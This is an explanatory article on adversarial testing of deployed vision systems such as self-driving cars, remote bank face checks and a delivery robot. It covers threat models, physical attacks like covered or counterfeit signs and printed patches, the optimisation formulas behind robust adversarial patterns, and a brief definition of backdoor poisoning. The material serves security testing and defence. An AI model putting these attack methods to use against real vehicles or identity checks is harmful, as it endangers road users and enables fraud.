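# Testing deployed vision and decision systems against deliberate attacks other than small perturbations

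## What is attacked, and what the small-perturbation model leaves out

Machine-learning systems that interpret images and other sensor data help to steer cars and decide who may open a bank account. Some people gain from these systems' mistakes, and a few try to cause them. Researchers call an input an *adversarial example* if an attacker has designed it to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition because it emphasizes the attacker. Under this definition, the input need not look unusual or resemble any other input.

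Most research has dealt with a narrower case, the small perturbation, which is a change that keeps an input within a fixed numerical distance of the original. For example, a researcher alters the pixels of an image that a model labels correctly, too slightly for a person to notice, and the model then labels it wrongly. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST, the United States standards institute, dates effective attacks of this type on neural networks to 2013 (NIST, 2025). Researchers had shown comparable weaknesses in spam filters by 2004.

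Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined, from the inside, machine-learning software with millions of users. They concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny adjustments to the numbers a model receives, and are not limited to small changes either. They can rearrange the scene in front of a camera or submit a false picture. Their options depend on the route from the world to the decision, so a tester begins by tracing that route.

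### A stop sign, from the road to the brakes

As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, its camera records the scene as a grid of pixel values many times a second. The perception model, here a detector, draws a box around each object it finds in a frame and labels it. A tracker links boxes from successive frames into one lasting object. A fusion step combines the camera's objects with those from radar and lidar (ranging by laser), and often with a stored map. The planner then selects an action, here slowing to a stop at the line, and a controller converts it into brake and steering commands. The car slows, and the next frame shows the sign from a new distance.

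An outsider can attack this chain at several points without breaking into the car's computer. The sign is the easiest target because anyone can remove it, cover it or stick a pattern on it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, lists projectors, lasers, infrared lamps and sound waves among the means of corrupting a camera's picture. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' label for such surveys.) False satellite-navigation signals can shift the car's estimate of its own position, and with it the place where the car expects a mapped sign. Some attacks in the survey target the planner without causing any sensor error. The attacker puts a real object where it makes the planner brake, and the car perceives that object correctly. Only the brake commands travel entirely inside the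 vehicle, so changing them directly requires an intrusion.

An error at one stage may disappear at the next. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often this happens with hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns on them, filmed the signs from the line of travel at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and ran four detectors on the footage. They then fed the detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

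The most important component here is the tracker, which registers an object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames and drops it after R consecutive misses. Baidu's driving system Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6. To hide a sign from it, an attacker must either prevent any run of four detections or cause six misses in a row before the car reaches the last point where it can still brake in time. With one of the published patterns, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the braking distance from 30 miles per hour is about 15 metres. If misses are independent between frames, as they were in the simulation, the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames with probability 0.096⁶, which is less than one in a million.

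Across five pairings of pattern and detector, the patterns hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to focus on distances just beyond the braking distance, and the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. It reached 100% against YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour. In that test, the sign disappeared in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. If frames were independent, the chance of the detector missing the sign in six consecutive frames would be 0.98⁶, or about 0.89.

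Per-frame success rates would have ranked these attacks badly. An original pattern hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 71% of frames but caused no violation, while the redesigned pattern that caused a violation in every run at 35 miles per hour had an overall per-frame rate of 62%. The 71% also overstates the original pattern's effect, because YOLO v2 missed even a clean sign in five of the nine distance bands behind that figure. The driving was simulated, with ten runs for each setting and no fusion step in the pipeline, so the violation rates show how the stages interact but cannot be used as estimates for any car on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign readers commonly memorise signs they have already seen. This difference from the tested pipeline matters for tracking and is probably one reason academic attacks succeed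 less often against commercial systems. Memorisation could also help an appearing attack, which makes a system detect an object that is not there, because a false sign might persist too.

Fusion also makes attacks harder. In many of the attack paths that Zhang and colleagues trace, the corrupted sensor must dominate the fused result. A misread sign, for example, leads to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data to contradict the camera. But *SoK* (2026), a later survey of multi-sensor fusion, warns against treating fusion purely as a defence, because dependencies between sensors create new openings for attack. Later stages can also enlarge an error. A false vehicle at medium range may be too far away to trigger hard braking, but if it appears to move, the prediction module can extrapolate its motion into the car's path.

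This stage-by-stage account fits modular systems. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving actions. A tester of an end-to-end car can still identify the sign, the sensor and the surrounding traffic as points of attack, but has no separate tracker or fusion output to inspect.

### A face check at a bank

A bank that opens accounts remotely may ask an applicant to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. Software checks that the video shows a live person, compares the face with the photograph on the document, and produces a similarity score. A decision rule combines the score with other information the bank has, then accepts the applicant, refuses them, or passes the case to an employee.

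The outsider has more control here than on the road, because the applicant supplies the whole scene and often the camera. In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows the sensor a fake or disguised subject, such as a mask or a replayed video. An applicant can also forge the document. If the video comes from the applicant's own phone, software on that phone may replace the recording before it reaches the bank, without any tampering with the bank's computers. Evtimov and colleagues consider it far easier to swap the image outright than to build a physical object that fools a camera.

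Such attempts are common. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or submitted pictures and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. The figure includes only attempts the company detected, so it does not show how many went undetected or what share succeeded. It also comes from benefit claims, where the check resembles a bank's but the incentives may differ.

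### The standard small-perturbation problem

Research on small perturbations leaves nearly all of this chain aside and studies the model alone. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an input at random and looks for the most damaging change within a budget:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

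Here x is the original input, a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel and colour, usually scaled so that 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. The correct label is y. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x entry by entry. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Training adjusts the model to reduce L, while the attacker chooses δ to increase it. "Arg max" means the δ that makes L largest.

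The norm ‖δ‖ₚ reduces the list of changes to a single size, and p determines how. The size is the largest change to any single entry when p = ∞, the square root of the sum of the squared changes when p = 2, and the number of entries that differ when p = 0. The bound ε, or budget, is the largest size allowed. A common choice for p = ∞ is 8/255. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each entry can change by up to eight steps.

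Finding the exact maximum is generally intractable, so attack programs approximate it in repeated small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the image back within the budget if it has gone outside. The researcher reports how often the model errs on the altered test images. A weak search makes a model look safer than it is, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than their designers had reported.

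This literature distinguishes between targeted and untargeted attacks, and the distinction applies to every kind of attack. An attack is *targeted* if the attacker needs a particular wrong output and *untargeted* if any wrong output will do. A fraudster impersonating a particular account holder needs a targeted attack, while a banned visitor trying to avoid recognition by a camera needs only an untargeted one. In the formula, a targeted attacker replaces y with the desired label and minimises the loss.

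Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A *white-box* attacker knows it fully, including the model's architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe outputs, as someone who owns the same type of car can. NIST places a range of grey-box cases between the two. Black-box attackers often prepare an attack on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and rely on transfer, meaning that the attack also works on a different model. Testers assume a white-box attacker to find the worst case, even where no real attacker would know so much.

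### One pixel to the right

Take a greyscale image, 224 pixels on a side, whose left half is black (0) and right half white (1). Move the picture one pixel to the right. In each row, the first white pixel turns black and nothing else changes:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest change to any pixel is 1.0, the full range from white to black. That is about 32 times the bound of 8/255, so the standard rules forbid the shift, although a person would barely notice it. Choosing another norm does not reliably make the shift count as small. Under p = 2 it has size √224, about 15, which is roughly twice the size of changing every pixel by 8/255. Under p = 0 the shift is small here, because it alters only 224 of 50,176 pixels, but the same shift applied to a detailed photograph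 would alter nearly all of them.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel shift fooled networks of the time in about 30% of cases. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested larger models by moving the crop by a pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would. They checked whether this changed the label or the model's internal representation. They counted the representation as changed if a different picture became the most similar among 1,300 others of the same class. An adversary choosing the worst one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's representation for about 38% of images but its label for only about 7%. For open-CLIP the figures were 43% and 15%. The representations were therefore less stable than the labels, which matters where a system uses the representation for another task, such as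 matching.

Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a numerically small change, such as removing a few important edges, can also transform what a person sees. A study of human perception, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), cautions against using any pixel norm to define a "small change", and against several proposed replacements. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, half of those because earlier papers had done so.

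The perturbation size ε does not measure how visible an attack is or how hard it is to carry out. A perturbation of 8/255 is tiny, but the attacker needs either direct access to the pixel values or a printed pattern that still works when distance, angle and light change. Gilmer and colleagues contrast this with knocking over the stop sign, which changes the pixels enormously but requires no knowledge of machine learning. They say this attack is certain to succeed against the model, although a car whose map records the sign might still stop.

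An attacker may not need to hide the change to an input. Borji notes that nobody watches each face that passes through a system built to process millions. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their input indistinguishable from an original, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but one who cannot manage it usually has other options. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose the input.

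Robustness inside the budget also carries over poorly to attacks outside it. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defence then known for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They defeated it on every image by altering only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and the digit stayed legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and without access to the model's internals.

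The small-perturbation problem still has one practical advantage. If a change below ε never alters what an image depicts, the original label still applies, and a computer can score any number of altered images without human help. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that critique, and two colleagues had earlier promoted the problem as a toy case, hoping that its solutions would extend to harder ones. So far they have not, and a tester can infer almost nothing from a high score at ε = 8/255 about how a system handles masks or missing signs.

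### Attacks at the time of use

The attacks covered here reach a finished system through its inputs and surroundings while it is in use. They include pushing the system outside its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is designed to work. NIST classifies errors that an attacker causes this way as evasion and separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model before deployment.

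In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model, which has learned to respond to it. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs control of data at both stages. On the road, a trigger and an ordinary adversarial sticker may look alike, but a trigger has to be fixed in the training data and the supply chain, which a field test does not examine.

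Ordinary computer intrusion is also separate. Someone who breaks into a bank's server and changes "refuse" to "accept" has not deceived the model, and NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity. An attack counts as coming through the input if the system's own equipment keeps working as designed, as when a receiver picks up a false satellite signal or a bank's software processes a doctored video from an applicant's phone.

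## Stating who attacks, for what, and with what freedom

After tracing the route from the world to the decision, a tester writes down who might interfere along it, and how. This statement, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robustness claim without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could simply rewrite the model. It also argues that an attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the stated threat model. If a vendor claims that a face check resists printed masks and a tester defeats it with a replayed video, the tester has learned something useful about the product but has not refuted the claim. Vendors choose their own claims, so a buyer still has to ask whether the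 stated attacker resembles the people who will attack the system.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and defender as a game. Its rules vary in the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, in who moves first, and in whether the game repeats.

### Goal, knowledge and order of play

The attacker's goal includes whether the attack is targeted or untargeted and which errors benefit the attacker. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless one is flagged as malicious. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) lists more specific goals for attacks on car cameras. One is to erase every pedestrian from the model's output while leaving the rest of the scene intact. Another is to make pedestrians appear smaller, which gives a false sense of their distance.

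A threat model should describe the attacker's knowledge more finely than white-box or black-box. Assion and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's scores, those who see only its final decision, those who get a limited number of queries, and those who see no output at all. Even attackers who see no output can film traffic, so anyone attacking a car can collect images similar to its training data.

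Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Fresh randomness at each decision meets this standard, but a fixed hidden number added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Gilmer and colleagues warn against assuming an all-knowing attacker where the system restricts what people can learn. For instance, a social media site might ban an account at its first prohibited upload, which leaves little room for trial and error. A tester can respect both points by assuming that the design is public and limiting queries only where the system enforces the limit.

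It matters whether the attacker or the defender commits to a method first, because the other can then adapt. If attackers commit first, their inputs form a pattern that the defender can learn by training on collected samples. If the defender commits first, attackers can design inputs for that particular defence. Gilmer and colleagues trace a cycle of failed defences to confusion on this point. Researchers published detectors that recognised the output of existing attacks, and others then broke many of these detectors with attacks that took them into account. Replaying last year's recorded attacks therefore tests whether a company has learned from them, but not how the system fares against someone who studies the current release.

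In a repeated game such as spam filtering, both sides revise their methods, so a filter that blocks the currently popular trick can be worth having even though spammers will eventually find another.

### Five action spaces

The action space is the set of inputs or changes to the world that the attacker can produce. Gilmer and colleagues define five kinds, based on where the attacker starts and what conditions the result must meet.

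| Action space | Starting point | Requirement on the result | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | The original content survives | Pirated stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It looks or sounds real to a person | Voice assistant; banned face |
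| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content or a working payload | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Stolen phone |

A pirate who restreams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original. The attack must start from that match and leave it clear enough to follow, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with heavy cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has the same action space, since the victim must remain recognisable, but the viewers are neutral.

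In the voice-assistant case, the attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, hoping to unlock a door or make a purchase. Gilmer and colleagues class this attack as non-suspicious only by assuming that a person is listening and that the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. If nobody is in the room, the attacker can use any sound, so the attack is unconstrained.

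The banned visitors want to get any one member of their group into an area where cameras compare faces with a list. The guards who patrol the area do not know the listed faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, in any disguise that passes for a real and mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, this attack would also be unconstrained.

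A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and some create images from scratch to avoid detection. Malware authors have similar freedom, except that their program must still run, a constraint unrelated to human perception.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has the most freedom, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything in front of its face recognition camera. The thief still has to build the object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat physical feasibility as a separate constraint. It limits what an attacker can make, while the five categories describe what the attacker must preserve and whom the result must satisfy. A threat model for a camera system needs to cover both, and to state who is watching, what they know and what they can do about an attack. For example, an attacker wearing a mask to fool the camera must also avoid a guard's suspicion at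 a staffed gate, but not at an unstaffed one.

### The knocked-over stop sign

The argument against treating small perturbations as a security problem runs as follows:

1. A defence improves security only against attackers who might plausibly appear, so the rules of a test should fit at least one real system.
2. The closest realistic counterpart to the standard small-perturbation rules is an attacker who must make an indistinguishable change.
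3. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a system whose attackers face this requirement.
4. In the scenarios that researchers usually cite, attackers have easier methods.
5. Robustness under the standard rules therefore has no clear relationship to security.

The stop sign supports the fourth premise. Many papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a sign to make self-driving cars crash. The pattern must survive changes in light and angle and transfer to a model the attacker may never have seen. The attacker could avoid both difficulties by knocking the sign over, putting a bag over it, or, for a targeted attack, covering it with a picture of another sign. Wind also blows signs down, so designers of self-driving cars must deal with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier would be better overall if it resisted subtle patterns but misread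 ordinary signs more often.

Other popular scenarios have the same weakness, often because a person checks the result later. If a driver designs a number plate that a traffic camera misreads, a human reviewer can still read the photograph, whereas mud or a retractable cover hides the number from both. If a fraudster alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, a bank teller who looks at the image can reverse the payment.

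The example is less convincing when the attacker needs the attack to last. The next road crew would notice a fallen sign, but a subtle pattern might stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede that inconspicuous attacks can last longer and are easier to deny, but they treat inconspicuousness as an advantage rather than a requirement.

The *test set attack* is a simple check in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This takes 50 attempts on average if the model errs independently on 2% of inputs, and ten if it errs on 10%. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs and so make this attack easier.

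Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, dissents from part of this reasoning. He holds that the total number of errors matters less in security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker is present. Let *q* be the share of inputs that come from attackers, *a*₀ and *a*₁ the accuracy of the undefended and defended models on ordinary inputs, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ their accuracy under attack. If the defence lowers the first accuracy and raises the second, it is worth using when

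$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{a_0-a_1}{b_1-b_0}$$

In the comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defence became worthwhile only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using small perturbations. Another defence was not the best choice at any value of *q*. The 7.1% threshold depends on a ten-step search for attacks, and a stronger search would lower *b*₁ and raise the threshold. The formula also counts every error equally, which would be a poor assumption for a car that might either miss a stop sign or brake for no reason.

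### What small perturbations are still good for

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, agree that the standard rules are "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend them as precise enough for principled work. In their view, a system that fails against small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too, though resisting small perturbations doesn't guarantee that it will resist realistic attacks.

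If a system scores poorly on small-perturbation tests, we can infer that it is vulnerable to an attacker who can use such perturbations, such as an applicant who sends a bank an image file. The inference is weaker for systems on the road. A model may be fragile to changes of 8/255 that nobody can deliver through a printed sign and a moving camera. Even printed patterns that often fooled the detector caused no violations when Wang and colleagues simulated the original attacks. A poor score is a good reason to investigate a deployed system, but it does not by itself establish that an outsider can make the system fail.

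Small perturbations can also expose flaws that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to this use, but they would prefer researchers to present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

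Although bounded perturbations are precisely defined, *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacking language models, describes even these as largely unsolved. It also warns that newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate, which makes progress difficult to track. Anyone who replaces the numerical budget with a more realistic attacker faces this difficulty, and has to state the new rules precisely enough for two testers to agree on whether an attack counts.

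A later paper, *AdVersarial* (2018), claims to supply the missing case. It examines ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and calls them a "perfect example" of a system for which imperceptible changes are the right threat model. The advertiser wants people to see the advertisement as designed and the ad-blocker to miss it. The researchers tested attacks on eight classifiers, seven for images and one for radio. In another scenario, an image placed beside a user's harmless post makes the ad-blocker hide the post.

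Ad-blocking is a real conflict in which subtle changes have obvious commercial value, so it weakens the third premise but probably does not overturn it. Readers of a web page do not see the unaltered advertisement alongside the altered one, and an advertiser can choose a different design from the start. The advertiser needs a page that looks normal and an advertisement that still sells, which is closer to the requirement for a non-suspicious or content-constrained input. Small perturbations are a convenient way to meet that need, but a visible change might work just as well.

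### A contest without a perturbation limit

In September 2018, two months after the critique appeared, Goodfellow and five other researchers proposed a contest that dropped the limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) asked defenders to build a model that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a confident mistake. The model could abstain, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean images.

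In the contest described in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), attackers received the model, its source code and its training code. They could submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, and Brown and Olsson suggest new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and images from generative models. An arbitrary picture has no original image to take its label from, so at least three people had to judge each one. They accepted a picture only if they were all certain of the answer and the object was real, complete and unobstructed. A defence was broken if it confidently misclassified one accepted picture. The first defence to survive 90 days with a bounty on it would win half the prize pool.

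The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that made small pixel changes and one that rotated and shifted the image. To show that fixed attacks were a weak test, they wrote a trivial defence that added random noise to the input and reported only all-or-nothing scores. It stopped both pixel attacks by removing the signals that guided their search, but left the underlying weakness in place. A tester who runs a fixed suite of attacks on a product faces the same problem, especially if the vendor knows the suite.

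On the leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an ordinary image classifier scored 100% on clean pictures and 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against all three attacks. Each model could abstain on a fifth of the images. According to an April 2020 status note, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. It appears never to have opened. In December 2025, Good First Issue's catalogue entry *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* still gave 17 September 2020 as the date of the last code change. The perfect score therefore covers only three known attacks, and the contest produced no result for the unrestricted attacker it was designed around.

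A later competition used the word "unrestricted" more loosely. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), entrants submitted programs that altered given images, and people scored whether the results kept their meaning and visual quality. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, these attacks are content-preserving perturbations with an added test of appearance.

The bird-or-bicycle rules also treat abstaining as safe, but abstaining is not always safe for a deployed system. A delivery robot that abstains usually stops, and stopping it may be the attacker's aim.

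### What the NIST taxonomy adds and leaves out

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, six capabilities and the attacker's knowledge. The goals are to disrupt the service (availability), to make it produce wrong outputs (integrity) or to extract private information (privacy). Gilmer and colleagues equate success with a labelling error, so they have no category for an attacker who stands in front of a robot and waits while it correctly recognises a person. The availability goal fits the result, although the attacks NIST lists under it use corrupted training data, corrupted models or queries that waste computing time.

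The NIST scheme also covers attacks throughout a model's life. The six attacker capabilities it lists include control of the training data, source code and model, and the ability to submit queries. But it describes attacks on a finished system in less detail than Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 scheme. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion mainly as modifying a sample so that it stays similar to the original, and define control of test data as the ability to add perturbations. They do not classify attackers by who chose the starting point or what the result must preserve. Yet their real-world examples include people in masks and wigs, who had no original image to stay close to. A tester can take the goal and the stage of attack from NIST, and the action space and order of play from Gilmer and colleagues.

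### A threat model for a delivery robot

The threat model below combines these parts with the headings that Assion and colleagues use for vehicle cameras. The company, prices and limits are invented. The threat model describes one kind of attacker. A teenager who wants to confuse the robot for a video would need a separate threat model, because the teenager would not care whether anyone noticed.

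| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and setting | A pavement robot with cameras, a locked parcel box and a remote operator who can view its video. Residential streets, dry weather, daylight and dusk. |
| Attacker | Two thieves with no training in machine learning. |
| Motive | To resell the parcel, worth about €150. |
| Goal | To keep the robot still for three minutes at a spot they have chosen, long enough to force the box. A perception error will do, and so will a correct decision to wait. |
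| Type of violation | Availability, during use. |
| Knowledge | The thieves have watched the robots for several weeks. The tester assumes they also know the rules for stopping and for alerting the operator. They see the robot's behaviour but not its scores or code. |
| Access | The pavement and anything a pedestrian could carry or leave there. No contact with the robot before it stops, and no access to its software or network. |
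| Budget | €200 of shop-bought materials, one day of preparation, and 20 attempts in a month of up to ten minutes each. |
| Constraint | Non-suspicious input. The operator looks at the video after the robot has waited for 60 seconds, and must take the scene for an ordinary obstruction. |
| Order of play | The company releases its software first. The thieves adapt after each attempt, and the company reviews long stops once a week. |
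| Easier methods | The thieves could follow robots until one gets stuck unaided, so the tester measures how often this happens. They could also lift a robot into a van, which the company tests separately with its tilt alarm and location tracking. |
| Harm | A stolen parcel and a broken box. A stationary robot may also force a wheelchair user into the road. |
| Claim under test | In 20 attempts within these limits, the thieves never hold the robot for three minutes without the operator raising an alarm. One success refutes the claim. |

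## Attacks that change objects, signs and surfaces

An attacker who can reach the scene can mislead a camera system with changes that are in plain view. Some, like the bag over the stop sign, take no technical skill, while others rely on a carefully designed pattern. Defences against patterns don't protect against the bag, so a tester has to try both kinds of change.

### Covered signs, counterfeit signs and unusual poses

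An attacker can copy a 30 km/h sign and mount it beside a motorway without knowing anything about the model. The model reads the sign correctly, so a more accurate sign reader offers no protection. The attack also works on every system that obeys signs, so the attacker does not need to check whether it transfers between models.

The defence has to come from outside the classifier, usually from the car's stored map. However, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that map data are often missing or out of date on new roads, at indoor sites and in construction zones. They also expect a car to brake if it reads a limit of 20 km/h where its map gives 80. Detecting the contradiction may therefore not prevent harm. A tester should vary how much of a covered sign remains visible, the size and height of a counterfeit, and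 whether the map contains the true sign.

An attacker can also mislead a detector just by tipping or turning an ordinary object. Training photographs mostly show vehicles on their wheels and signs facing the traffic. They rarely show the outline of an overturned lorry, although a person recognises it at once.

A tester can look for bad poses by rotating a 3D model of the object in small steps in a simulator, noting the orientations that the detector misses, and repeating the worst ones with a real object. The search should also vary distance and background, because both affect how clearly the outline stands out. The range of rotation matters too. Zimmer and colleagues allowed for signs rotated by up to 6°, which covers careless mounting but not a vandal turning a sign upside down. Training on more poses helps with the poses included. Radar or lidar can detect an obstacle in any position,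 but neither can reliably read a sign.

### How a printed pattern survives a change of view

A perturbation computed for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, blamed shifts in viewpoint, camera noise and other natural changes. Their method, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), searches for one pattern that fools the model on average across many simulated views. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, write the problem as

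$$\min_{\tilde x}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\,t(\tilde x),\,\tilde y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(\tilde x),\,t(x))\big] < \varepsilon_0$$

Here x is the picture of the original sign and x̃ is the attacker's version. Each t is one simulated change of view, such as tilting, shrinking or darkening the sign. T is the probability distribution of these changes, and 𝔼 is the average over T. L is the loss, as before, for the label ỹ the attacker wants, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The function d measures how far the altered sign differs from the original in the same view, and ε₀ limits the average difference.

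The search runs in rounds. In each round the program draws a batch of random views, applies them to the current pattern, averages the losses, and adjusts the pattern to lower that average. For printed signs, Morgulis and colleagues started from a version with a mask and a penalty in place of the fixed limit:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(\theta,\,t_i(x+M\cdot\delta),\,\tilde y\big) + \max\big(\|\delta\|_p,\ \varepsilon_{min}\big)$$

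The mask M is 1 on the sign and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the change δ off the background. B is the number of views in a round. Morgulis and colleagues drew 32 new views in each round, so 3,000 rounds covered 96,000 views. The last term penalises large changes, but shrinking a change below ε_min does not reduce the penalty further, because very faint changes may vanish when the attacker enlarges the pattern for printing. The weight c sets how much the attacker values fooling the model over staying inconspicuous. Robust Physical Perturbations, another well-known sticker attack, adds a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

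Making the pattern more robust also makes it more visible. The smallest sign image that Zimmer and colleagues allowed for was 18 pixels across. If the sign is 60 cm wide, each pixel covers more than 3 cm, and the camera averages away finer detail. A change of angle shifts the remaining detail onto different pixels, so adjustments that help the attack in one view can weaken it in another. Large, high-contrast shapes survive best, but the attacker has to relax the limit on visibility to use them. Morgulis and colleagues found that only "relatively aggressive" changes still worked after resizing and printing. They restricted the pattern to shades of grey so that drivers might take it for wear or sun damage.

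Expectation over transformation (EOT) prepares a pattern only for the views in T, the distribution of transformations used to optimize it. Wang and colleagues' redesigned stop signs, optimized mainly for distances just beyond the braking distance, show how much the choice of T matters. If a printed attack fails on a test track, the tester should compare T with the light, distances and speeds on the track before crediting the system with robustness. An attacker who included low sun or motion blur in T might have succeeded.

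### Patches and posters

A patch is a printed area whose contents the attacker can choose freely. It can be a poster on a wall, or it can be placed on the back of a van to disturb a following car's estimate of the distance between them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the car ahead and measured the error in the estimated distance to that car.

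The strongest attack produced an average error of 34 metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres, and about 8 metres at longer ranges. Random noise in the same place caused an error of only 0.3 metres at close range. Tests with dirt or random graffiti are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a designed patch. The patch probably caused larger errors at close range because it filled more of the picture. Chen and colleagues edited the frames digitally, but a physical patch would also have to work despite distortion from printing, lighting and the camera.

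Flat patches also depend on the viewing angle. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, report that earlier patches against single-camera depth estimation affected only a small area and failed from other viewpoints, and they designed a texture for the surface of a three-dimensional object instead. The Max Planck Society's *Colour patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track* describes a small, stationary printed pattern that made motion-estimation software report motion in the wrong direction across large parts of the scene. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track*, nevertheless called the risk to cars on the road extremely low. UC Irvine (2025) reported that stickers on signs have also misled consumer vehicles.

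PatchCleanser, a defence against patch attacks, covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the model's answer changes. If a patch caused the answer, covering the patch should change it. Zimmer and colleagues identify two problems with using it on traffic signs. The cover must be larger than the patch, which is impossible if the pattern fills the sign. Covering a digit also makes the speed limit on an unaltered sign ambiguous.

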